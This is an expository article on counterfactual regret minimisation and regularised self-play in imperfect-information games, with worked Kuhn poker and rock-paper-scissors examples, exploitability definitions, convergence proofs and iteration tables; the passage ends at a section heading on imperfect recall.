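# Counterfactual regret minimisation and regularised self-play in imperfect-information games, and how exploitable the resulting agents are

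## Imperfect-information games, equilibrium and exploitability

In an imperfect-information game, at least one player does not know everything that has happened, such as the cards in an opponent's hand or a move the opponent makes at the same time. Poker is the usual example, and researchers also model auctions, negotiations and computer security this way. Two families of methods have produced the strongest computer players for these games. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which led in poker, tracks how much better each action would have done and shifts play towards the actions that would have done better. Regularised self-play, which led in the board game Stratego, trains an agent on games against itself and adds a penalty that keeps its play close to a reference strategy. Both methods aim at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent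 that reached an exact equilibrium could not lose on average to any opponent, provided the players alternated seats.

In practice, agents only approximate an equilibrium, and good results against ordinary opponents do not show how closely. In Go, programs stronger than any human have lost to adversaries that researchers trained solely to beat them, even though amateurs can beat those adversaries. Whether agents built to approach an equilibrium fare better depends on how much a purpose-built opponent could win from them. Game theorists call this amount exploitability and define it exactly.

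### Game trees and information sets

A game tree shows every way a game can unfold. Each node is a situation, each branch is an action open to the player whose turn it is, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. Chance counts as an extra player whose actions, such as dealing cards or rolling dice, have fixed, known probabilities. This is enough to describe chess and backgammon, but games with hidden information also need information sets (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). An information set contains all the situations that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must act the same way in all of them.

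In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut poker down to three cards and a single bet so that he could compute every optimal way of playing it. Researchers still test algorithms on his game. Each player pays an ante of 1 chip and draws one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king (Kuhn numbered them 1, 2 and 3). The first player then passes or bets 1 more chip. A player who faces a bet either calls it, by paying 1 chip, or folds and loses the ante. Five sequences of play are possible:

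| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | | higher card wins 1 |
| passes | bets | folds | second player wins 1 |
| passes | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

The tree has six possible deals and thirty end points. A first player holding the queen cannot know whether the opponent holds the jack or the king, so those two situations form one information set. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards in each of two betting situations.

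A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, gives a probability for each action at each information set. In Kuhn poker, six numbers describe a player's policy. A player could instead choose at random, before the cards are dealt, from a list of complete plans such as "pass with a jack, call with a queen, bet with a king". Kuhn counted 27 such plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Players can achieve with a policy anything they can achieve by choosing plans at random, as long as the game has perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Most of the theory assumes perfect recall. Schmid notes that without it, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

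### Best responses, equilibrium and the value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so player 1's average payoff describes the outcome for both. This payoff is J(π₁, π₂) when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂. Player 1 tries to maximise J and player 2 tries to minimise it.

A best response is a policy with the highest expected payoff against a fixed opposing policy. It never has to randomise, because a fixed opponent turns the game into a single-player decision problem. One can compute it by working backwards from the ends of the game tree and picking the best action at each information set. Hidden information complicates the calculation, because the player must know how likely each situation in an information set is, which depends on the opponent's earlier play. For example, whether a player holding a queen should call a bet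 depends on how often the opponent bets with a jack and how often with a king.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the most that player 1 can guarantee against the worst possible opponent equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. This amount is the value of the game, and the policies that secure it are exactly the equilibrium policies. A player can therefore pick any equilibrium policy, regardless of which one the opponent has picked.

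The guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two players or when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Schmid illustrates this with two drivers approaching a crossroads. A driver who stops gets nothing, a driver who goes while the other stops gains something, and if both go they crash. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second stops, and in another the roles are reversed. If each driver follows the equilibrium that suits them, both go and they crash.

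### Exploitability

Exploitability is what a best response wins from a policy above the value of the game, averaged over the two seats. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it for a pair of policies π = (π₁, π₂), one for each seat, as

expl(π) = ( max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ) / 2

where the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ that player 1 could adopt and the minimum over all policies π₂′ open to player 2. The first term is the payoff in player 1's seat to a best response against π₂. The second is the payoff that π₁ still earns when player 2 plays a best response to it. The value of the game does not appear because it cancels: an advantage that the rules give to one seat helps the best response in that seat and hurts it equally in the other. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information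 Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, define exploitability for each player separately, as the shortfall from the equilibrium payoff when the opponent plays a best response. The average of the two shortfalls is the formula above. Some researchers leave out the halving, which makes their figures twice as large.

Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, shows how the formula works. If an agent always plays rock, paper beats it every time from either seat, so its exploitability is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the worst possible score. If the agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is still paper, which wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. Paper then averages 0.25 points per game, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has exploitability 0, because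 every reply to it averages 0 points.

When exploitability is 0, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can do better than tie on average if the players alternate seats, though the opponent may still win any single game by luck. The measure assumes an opponent who knows the policy in full, but not the random draws made from it. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) mention one argument for this seemingly pessimistic assumption, which is that an adversary who plays often enough will eventually work the policy out. An adversary trained by computer against a frozen copy of an agent is in much the same position.

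A policy with low exploitability does not necessarily win much. The uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors is unexploitable, but it averages 0 even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win a point every game. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, even policies whose exploitability is low but not zero tend to win reliably in practice. This is an observation about the mistakes people and programs make in such games, and no theorem supports it.

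Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response, which takes a pass through the game. This is quick in Kuhn poker. The version of no-limit Texas hold'em long used for computer competitions has about 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets, according to Schmid's table, so researchers have to estimate exploitability instead.

### Why hidden information calls for randomising

In a perfect-information game such as chess, a player can play optimally without randomising, because always making the same best move in a given position loses nothing. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where moves are hidden and any predictable policy loses every game to an opponent who knows it. Poker players randomise for the same reason, but in poker the hidden cards also make decisions that look separate depend on each other.

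In Kuhn poker, the amount the first player earns by betting with a king depends on what that player would do with a jack. If the player always bets with a king and never with a jack, an opponent who knows this folds every queen, and the bet with the king earns 1 chip. If the player always bets with both cards, the same opponent does better to call with a queen. The bet with the king then earns 1.5 chips on average, 1 when the opponent folds a jack and 2 when the opponent calls with a queen. However, a bet with a jack now loses 2 chips, where a pass would have lost 1.

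Brown and colleagues point out that in imperfect-information games the value of an action may depend on the probability with which the player chooses it. Chess and Go programs judge a move by the value of the position it leads to, and this dependence breaks that method. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player shows scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does so, all three moves earn 0 on average. A program that looks one move ahead therefore finds three equal values and cannot tell from them that it should play scissors half as often as rock or paper. If it plays scissors more often than that, an opponent who knows can profit by playing rock.

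Brown and colleagues use a second construction to show what information is missing. In the original card game, each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn the player announces a table of 156 probabilities, with a row for each card they might hold giving the chances of folding, calling and raising, and the referee draws an action from the row for the real card. If the players in the original game know each other's policies, the two games are strategically identical. A move in the modified game is the whole table, which has a well-defined value even though a single row does not.

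### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn began by discarding bad choices. Nobody should call a bet with a jack or fold a king. The first player also has no reason to open with a bet on a queen, because only a king will call it, while a pass may tempt the opponent to bluff with a jack. After these eliminations and a similar one for the second player's queen, three probabilities remain open for the first player and two for the second. The equilibria are as follows, with α anywhere from 0 to 1/3:

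| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: probability of betting | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player has passed and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player after a pass: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Kuhn proved that in his three-card poker game, the second player has a single equilibrium policy and the first player has infinitely many. The first player's policies differ in how often the player bluffs (bets with a jack) and underbids (passes with a king).

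The ratios in the table leave the opponent with nothing to gain by switching actions. The first player bets kings three times as often as jacks, so when a second player holding a queen faces a bet, it comes from a king with probability 3/4. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, an average loss of 1, which is the same as folding. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player would always call with a queen, and if less often, would always fold it. The second player's calling rate likewise leaves the first player with nothing to gain by choosing between betting and passing a jack. Betting a jack into a queen wins 1 chip two times in three and loses 2 chips otherwise, for an average of 0, while betting it into a king always loses 2. Since the two cases are equally likely, the bluff loses 1 chip on average, the same as a pass.

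The value of the game also follows from the table. Under equilibrium play, the first player averages −1 with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and 7/6 with a king, for a mean of −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this small disadvantage to having to take the initiative. But when the bet is twice the ante, he found an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs, and the value is 0.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a paper about a poker agent that learns to exploit weak opponents, gives exact figures for two poor players of Kuhn poker. The "nit" bets and calls only with a king. The "maniac" bets with every jack and every king, and calls every bet with a queen. A best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from either of them, averaged over the seats, so both have an exploitability of 0.25. An equilibrium policy wins nothing from them on average, because of the indifference just described.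 Both players take only actions that some equilibrium policy also takes, but with the wrong frequency, and against an equilibrium opponent the frequency doesn't affect their average result.

An opponent who never bets and never calls does lose to equilibrium play, because they fold even a king. In the table above, the equilibrium policies win between 0.11 and 0.22 chips a hand from this opponent, depending on α. Murgoci and colleagues point out that a best response bets every hand and wins a full chip each time.

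## Regret minimisation and why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Kuhn solved his poker game by hand, but for larger games researchers usually have a program play both sides for many rounds and adjust each side's policy after each one. Many of these programs base the adjustments on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players keep their average regret low, their average policies are close to an equilibrium.

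### Regret and regret matching

Suppose a player has used the policies x₁, x₂, …, x_T over T rounds, while the opponent used y₁, y₂, …, y_T. The player's regret for an action a is

R(a) = Σ [ J(a, yₜ) − J(xₜ, yₜ) ]

where the sum runs over all rounds and J is the player's expected payoff. The largest R(a) is the player's external regret, and dividing it by T gives the average regret per round. The comparison is only with a single action repeated throughout. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, a player who foresaw this could win every round. However, any one action repeated throughout would average 0, so a player who merely ties has no regret.

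Regret matching keeps regret low by having the player choose each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret. Actions with zero or negative regret get no probability, and if no regret is positive, the player plays uniformly. Suppose a player opens with rock and loses to paper. Rock earned −1, paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 0, 1 and 2. The player next plays rock with probability 0, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 2/3.

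If the opponent then switches to rock, this policy earns −1/3 on average. The round adds 1/3 to the regret for rock and 4/3 to the regret for paper, and subtracts 2/3 from the regret for scissors. The totals become 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, and the next policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/12, 7/12 and 4/12.

As Brown and Sandholm state the guarantee, a player who uses regret matching for T rounds has a regret of at most

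Δ × √(|A| × T)

where Δ is the range of payoffs and |A| is the number of actions. The bound holds against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs range from −1 to 1, so Δ is 2, and after 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 2 × √30,000, or about 346. This is about 0.035 per round. Halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

The proof bounds the sum of the squared positive regrets, which Brown and Sandholm (2016), in *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*, call the potential function. In any round, the new regrets average to zero when weighted by the probabilities the player used, because the player's payoff is the same weighted average of the actions' payoffs. Under regret matching, these probabilities are proportional to the positive accumulated regrets, so the new regrets also sum to zero when weighted by the positive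 accumulated regrets. In the second round above, the accumulated regrets were 0, 1 and 2 and the new ones were 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3, so the weighted sum is 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 4/3 + 2 × (−2/3) = 0. The cross terms therefore cancel when one squares the updated regrets and adds them up. Each round adds at most |A| × Δ² to the potential, so after T rounds the potential is at most |A| × Δ² × T, and no single regret can exceed the square root of this bound.

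The bound depends on randomising. A predictable player in rock-paper-scissors can lose every round, even though at least one fixed action would have averaged 0 or better, so that player's regret can grow by an average of at least 1 per round.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game both players' average regret is at most ε. Their average policies, x̄ and ȳ, then form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone. The proof has four steps, with J as player 1's payoff:

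1. Let v be player 1's average payoff over all the rounds. Since player 1's average regret is at most ε, no single action would have averaged more than v + ε against y₁, …, y_T. A policy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so no fixed policy x would have either.
2. Playing x against each of y₁, …, y_T in turn earns the same on average as playing x against ȳ. So J(x, ȳ) ≤ v + ε for every policy x.
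3. Player 2 receives −J in every round and so averages −v. The same argument for player 2 gives J(x̄, y) ≥ v − ε for every policy y.
4. With y = ȳ, step 3 gives J(x̄, ȳ) ≥ v − ε. Step 2 then gives J(x, ȳ) ≤ J(x̄, ȳ) + 2ε, so player 1 gains at most 2ε by switching from x̄ to any x. Setting x = x̄ in step 2 gives the same limit for player 2.

The proof also gives the exact exploitability of the average policies. A best response to ȳ earns v plus player 1's average regret, and a best response to x̄ holds player 1 to v minus player 2's average regret. Exploitability is half the difference between these two payoffs, so it equals the mean of the two average regrets. After 10,000 rounds of regret matching in rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is at most 0.035.

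Rudolph and colleagues explain that, in a game with several moves, using an average policy is equivalent to picking one of the past policies at random before each game and following it to the end. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the theorem to such games by tracking regrets separately at every information set.

Step 2 relies on there being only two players. With a third, player 1's payoff in each round depends on the joint behaviour of two opponents, and averaging each opponent's policy separately loses the correlation between them. If both opponents play heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, each has an average policy of half heads and half tails. Opponents who drew independently from those averages would mismatch half the time, although the two never mismatched in the actual rounds.

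The argument uses the zero-sum assumption at step 3, where player 2's average payoff is exactly −v. This turns player 2's low regret into a lower bound on player 1's payoff. If the players' interests overlap, player 2's regret concerns a different set of payoffs, so it does not bound what player 1 receives when both use their average policies.

### What low regret means in other games

Without these two conditions, the record of play between players who minimise regret still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one for each player, from which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a single action while the others kept following the distribution. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because the gain from such a commitment is the player's average regret. But the distribution may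 contain correlations that arose during play, which a player cannot reproduce alone.

In the earlier example of two drivers at a crossroads, suppose a driver gains 1 by going while the other stops and 0 by stopping, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If they take turns, each averages 0.5. Neither has any regret, because always going would have averaged −4.5 and always stopping 0. But each driver's average policy is to go half the time, and if both do this independently, they crash in a quarter of cases and average −2.25. Against someone who always goes, this policy would average −5, although always stopping would have guaranteed 0. A coarse correlated equilibrium therefore does not protect an individual player the way a Nash equilibrium does in a two-player zero-sum game.

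Having no regret does not rule out plainly bad actions. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a proof that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Suppose two friends earn 1 point each if they go to the same one of two cafés, and can reach either café by a free road or by a toll road that costs 0.1. If they switch cafés together every day and always take the toll road, each averages 0.9. A friend who always took the free road to the same café while the other kept switching would average only 0.5, so neither has regret, even though each could have earned 0.1 more every day by taking the free road to that day's café.

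The original form of regret matching excludes this case. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell kept a separate regret for every pair of actions j and k, measuring how much more a player would have earned by playing k every time they played j. By this measure, the friends do regret taking the toll road to a café instead of the free road to the same café. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player follows their rule, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by replacing one action with another wherever it occurs. This holds for any number of players. They also asked whether a procedure of this kind could guarantee a Nash equilibrium, and answered "definitely 'no'". A Nash equilibrium requires players to act independently, and players who all react to the same history generally won't. The set of Nash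 equilibria is also much more complicated than the set of correlated equilibria, so they saw no reason to expect a simple rule always to find it.

### Why the latest policy can circle the equilibrium

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the theorem covers only the average policy. The last iterate, the policy the players are using when training stops, can remain far from equilibrium. In the following trace of rock-paper-scissors, both players use regret matching and begin with rock. They always have the same policy, so each player's expected payoff is zero in every round. Probabilities and regrets are listed in the order rock, paper, scissors.

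| Round | Policy in this round | Regrets after the round | Exploitability of this policy | Exploitability of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.46, 0, 0.54 | 1.82, −2.89, 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.36, −0.97, −1.39 | 1 | 0.20 |
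| 16 | 0.54, 0.46, 0 | 1.59, 2.26, −3.85 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0, 1, 0 | −1.64, 3.03, −1.39 | 1 | 0.15 |

The players move from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and back to rock. In round 20 both play only paper, which is as exploitable as a policy can be. Over all 20 rounds, however, they played rock 40.7% of the time, paper 33.7% and scissors 25.6%, and the exploitability of this average has fallen to 0.15. The accumulated regret for an action here is the number of rounds multiplied by what the action earns against the average policy so far. Regret matching therefore corrects imbalances in the average. When past play contains too much rock, both players switch to paper and stay with it until there has been too much paper.

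*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proved that counterfactual regret minimisation with regret matching can fail to converge in the last iterate, even in rock-paper-scissors. Other learning rules also cycle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a family of rules in which each player maximises total past payoff minus a penalty that favours mixed policies. In continuous time, each player's average regret under these rules shrinks as 1/t, so the average policies converge quickly. But in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, because a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant. Each player's policy in such an equilibrium earns exactly the value of the game against every opponent, so the terms that would change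 the distance cancel between the two players.

If the equilibrium never uses some actions, the players eventually abandon them and cycle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that these rules can converge only when the game has a single equilibrium, in which no player randomises. The penalty does not prevent cycling because its size stays fixed while the total payoff it is weighed against keeps growing. Regularised self-play can stop the cycling because it applies a penalty afresh in every round, which keeps the penalty's strength from fading.

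When players update in discrete rounds, their strategies can spiral away from equilibrium. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, belongs to the same family and plays each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its accumulated payoff times a step size. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves that when players use this method in rock-paper-scissors, starting from any mixture of all three actions other than the uniform one, they move ever further from equilibrium, as measured by relative entropy. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) shows that with a constant step size the method is also chaotic in zero-sum games. In their example, matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Tiny differences in the players' starting preferences between heads and tails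 grow exponentially, so an observer cannot predict their later preferences, even though their time averages stay close to equilibrium.

### Algorithms whose last iterate converges

Averaging requires the program to store a second copy of the policy, and the average still includes poor policies from early rounds. Averaging is harder still when the policies are neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not in general average their behaviour. Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy is good enough to use without averaging.

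Small changes to regret matching do not always make the latest policies converge to equilibrium. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) tested regret matching+, a variant that resets negative regrets to zero after every round. Their test game had three actions per player, payoffs between −4 and 3, and a single equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, the exploitability of the latest policies was still of the order of 0.05 (they report the sum over both players, which is twice as large). Predicting the next round's payoffs did not improve on this, and neither did having the players update in turn, but a version with both changes converged quickly. These results are numerical, but Cai and colleagues did prove that regret matching+ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, where each policy is the only best response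 to the other. An equilibrium that requires randomising cannot be strict, and they do not expect the condition to hold in practice.

In large games, the last policy sometimes does better than theory suggests. Lee and colleagues note that in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, earlier researchers found that the last policy of a method based on regret matching+ was better than its average. Lee and colleagues also proved that the last policy converges to equilibrium in sequential games for several "optimistic" algorithms, which use the previous round's payoffs to predict the next. For one of these, they proved that the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially if the equilibrium is unique. Even Kuhn poker fails this condition, because its first player has infinitely many equilibrium policies.

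Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, removed the uniqueness condition for a variant of regret matching that divides each update by the overall size of the accumulated regrets. In each round, both players take a trial step and then update using the payoffs observed there. Li and Huang proved that the accumulated regrets stop growing, so the effective step size settles at a fixed level, and that the players' policies converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game where each player chooses once. They also derived a condition under which the remaining error near a unique equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. In tests on 216 random games, the condition held in all 184 whose limit they could determine numerically.

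The corresponding result for sequential games is weaker. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that if counterfactual regret minimisation uses the same variant, the best policy pair found in T rounds approaches equilibrium at rate 1/√T. The result does not establish whether the final pair is close to equilibrium, and it requires the game to have an equilibrium under which play reaches every information set with positive probability.

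## How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Regret matching, as described so far, suits games in which each player chooses once. One could apply it to poker by treating every complete plan as a single action, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. In Kuhn poker, CFR keeps two regrets at each of twelve information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player with low regret at every information set also has low regret over the whole game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies therefore approach an equilibrium.

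### Counterfactual values

To compute regrets at an information set, a program needs a value for each action there. CFR uses the counterfactual value, which for action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ w(h) × u(h, a)

where the sum runs over all the situations h in I. The weight w(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to h. The payoff u(h, a) is what the player expects from taking action a at h if both players then follow their current policies. The value of the information set, v(I), is the average of v(I, a) over the actions, weighted by the player's current probabilities. The regret for an action in one iteration is v(I, a) − v(I), and the program adds these regrets up over the iterations.

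Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with equal probability, and the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player holds either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6 and the first player bets half the time, so each situation has weight 1/12. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so calling has a counterfactual value of 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses 1 chip in both cases, so its value is −1/6. The current policy mixes the two equally and is worth −1/12. The regrets are therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so under regret matching the player always calls in the next iteration.

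The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had set out to reach the information set. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 14—Learning in Extensive Form Games*, gives an example in which player 1 takes a branch with probability 0.4 and player 2 then continues along it with probability 0.7. Player 1 then chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2 with equal probability. Play reaches this decision 28% of the time, but its counterfactual value is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, because the weight excludes player 1's own probability of 0.4.

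### The algorithm

In each iteration, the program goes through the whole game tree once for each player. On the way down, it calculates the probabilities of reaching each situation by multiplying the probabilities along the path, and on the way back up, it passes up the payoffs. The pseudocode below is based on Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013), but it visits every deal instead of a random one and updates both players' policies together.

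```
set every regret and every total to 0, and every policy to uniform
repeat T times:
    for each player i:
        WALK(start of the game, i, 1, 1)
    for each information set I:
        policy[I] = regret matching applied to regret[I]

WALK(h, i, own, others):
    if the game is over at h:
        return player i's payoff
    if chance or the opponent moves at h:
        return the sum over actions a of
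            P(a) × WALK(h then a, i, own, others × P(a))
    I = the information set that contains h
    for each action a:
        value[a] = WALK(h then a, i, own × policy[I][a], others)
    mean = the sum over actions a of policy[I][a] × value[a]
    for each action a:
        regret[I][a] += others × (value[a] − mean)
        total[I][a]  += own × policy[I][a]
    return mean
```

Here "others" is the weight w(h), and "own" is the probability that the player's own choices lead to h. After the last iteration, the program divides the totals at each information set by their sum, which gives the average policy:

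average probability of a at I = Σ qₜ(I) × πₜ(I, a) / Σ qₜ(I)

Here πₜ is the player's policy in iteration t, and qₜ(I) is the probability that the player's own choices under that policy lead to I. As with regret matching, the guarantee applies to this average, not the final policy.

The average is weighted by qₜ so that it matches the play of someone who picks one past policy at random and follows it for a whole game. In the first three iterations of Kuhn poker, a first player with a queen passes with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4. If the second player then bets, the first player calls with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The second policy never passes with a queen, so a player who has passed with one cannot be following it. The weighted average is (1/2 × 1/2 + 0 × 1 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2 + 0 + 1/4) = 2/3, whereas the unweighted average is 5/6.

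### Thirty iterations of Kuhn poker

At equilibrium, a second player with a queen calls one bet in three, but after the first iteration of CFR the player calls every time. The table shows this decision over thirty iterations, along with the first player's bets with the jack and the king, which determine whether calling is profitable. The second player makes only one decision per hand, so the policies from all iterations count equally in that player's average.

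| Iteration | First player bets a jack | First player bets a king | Second player calls with a queen | Average calling rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
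| 27 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Calling with a queen beats folding only if the first player bets jacks more than a third as often as kings. In iteration 2 the first player bets with everything, so calling is clearly better. But bluffing loses extra chips against someone who always calls, so the first player stops bluffing by iteration 4. From then on the second player's regret for folding rises, but it starts well below zero and turns positive only after iteration 9. By iteration 11 the second player folds every queen.

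Bluffing with a jack is now profitable again, but the first player has built up a large negative regret for it, which later gains do not cancel until iteration 23. Meanwhile, the second player has begun to bet every jack after a pass, so the first player does better by passing with a king and calling that bet. As a result, all the first player's bets are bluffs by iteration 24. The second player starts calling again in iteration 30.

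The calling rate never settles during these thirty iterations, but its average falls from a peak of 0.94 to 0.31, close to the equilibrium rate of 1/3. The first player stops bluffing when the second calls too often on average, because bluffing then gains negative regret, and starts again when the second calls too rarely. Since the second player has only one equilibrium policy, the average must approach this rate as the iterations continue.

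### Why the player's own probability is left out

CFR does not weight regrets by the player's own probability of reaching an information set, so a player can keep learning what to do at one it no longer reaches. In iteration 2, a first player with a queen always bets, so it never has to decide whether to call a bet after passing. Betting has a counterfactual value of −1/6, while passing is worth 0 if the player then calls and −1/3 if it folds. Whether passing is better than betting therefore depends on a decision the player currently never reaches. CFR keeps updating that decision because the second player would bet after a pass, and in iteration 3 the first player begins to pass with a queen some of the time.

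The weight has to keep the probabilities of chance and the opponent because they determine how likely each situation in an information set is, and because they make the regret reflect how often the opponent lets the decision arise. In iteration 2 the first player never passes, so what the second player would do after a pass has no effect on the payoff, and the regrets there do not change. Brown and Sandholm point out that a program can skip such branches when it updates a player's regrets, and report that this makes the computation 30 times faster in some games.

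### From local regrets to total regret

The decomposition theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues connects the separate regrets with the player's regret in the whole game:

total regret ≤ Σ max(0, largest accumulated regret at I)

where the sum runs over all of the player's information sets. The total regret compares the player's actual payoffs with those of the best fixed policy for the whole game, which may differ from the player's policies at many information sets at once.

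To see why the theorem holds, fix an alternative policy and switch the player to it one information set at a time, starting at the top of the tree. When the switch reaches information set I, the player already follows the alternative policy at earlier decisions and still follows the current policy at later ones. The switch at I therefore changes the expected payoff by

q′(I) × Σ π′(I, a) × [ v(I, a) − v(I) ]

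where π′ is the alternative policy, q′(I) is the probability that its choices lead to I, and the sum runs over the actions. The bracket is the regret that CFR records. The player's current probability of reaching I does not appear, because a player who has switched gets to I by following the alternative policy.

In iteration 2, the first player always bets with a queen, so the regret for passing is 0 − (−1/6) = 1/6. If the player passed and then faced a bet, the current policy would call, so the regret for folding there is −1/3 − 0 = −1/3. The two regrets add up to −1/6, which is the change in value from betting (−1/6) to passing and then folding (−1/3).

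The alternative policy is the same in every iteration, so q′(I) and π′(I, a) stay fixed when we add up the gains. The total gain is therefore a weighted sum of the accumulated regrets, with weights between 0 and 1. This sum cannot decrease if we replace the mixture at each information set with the largest regret there, count negative terms as 0 and raise q′(I) to 1, which gives the theorem's bound. The total regret is often much smaller than this bound, because no single policy leads to every information set with probability 1.

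Let |I| now be the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them, with Δ and T as before. Adding up the regret-matching bound over the information sets shows that the average regret is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound is about 34/√T. It takes 11.5 million iterations to guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.01 chips. Zinkevich and colleagues found a tighter bound for poker by using the fact that both players see all the betting. For any one sequence of bets, the probabilities of the player's possible hands add up to 1, so the information sets for those hands together add only as much to the bound as one. Kuhn poker has two betting situations per player, so the same guarantee takes 1.28 million iterations with the tighter bound.

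Unlike the step from low regret to equilibrium, the decomposition theorem holds for any number of players and does not require a zero-sum game.

The theory also assumes that both players update at the same time. Brown and Sandholm note that programs do far better in practice if the players take turns, so that each responds to the other's newest policy. The usual proof then fails, because the two players measure their regrets against different pairs of policies and their average payoffs no longer cancel. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites a sequence of alternating updates in which both players have zero regret but their average policies are highly exploitable. The paper adds a term to the exploitability bound that depends on how much each update improves a player's policy. It then proves that updates do improve the policy in CFR and in CFR+, a later variant based on regret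 matching+. This recovers the original bound for CFR+.

### What goes wrong when players forget

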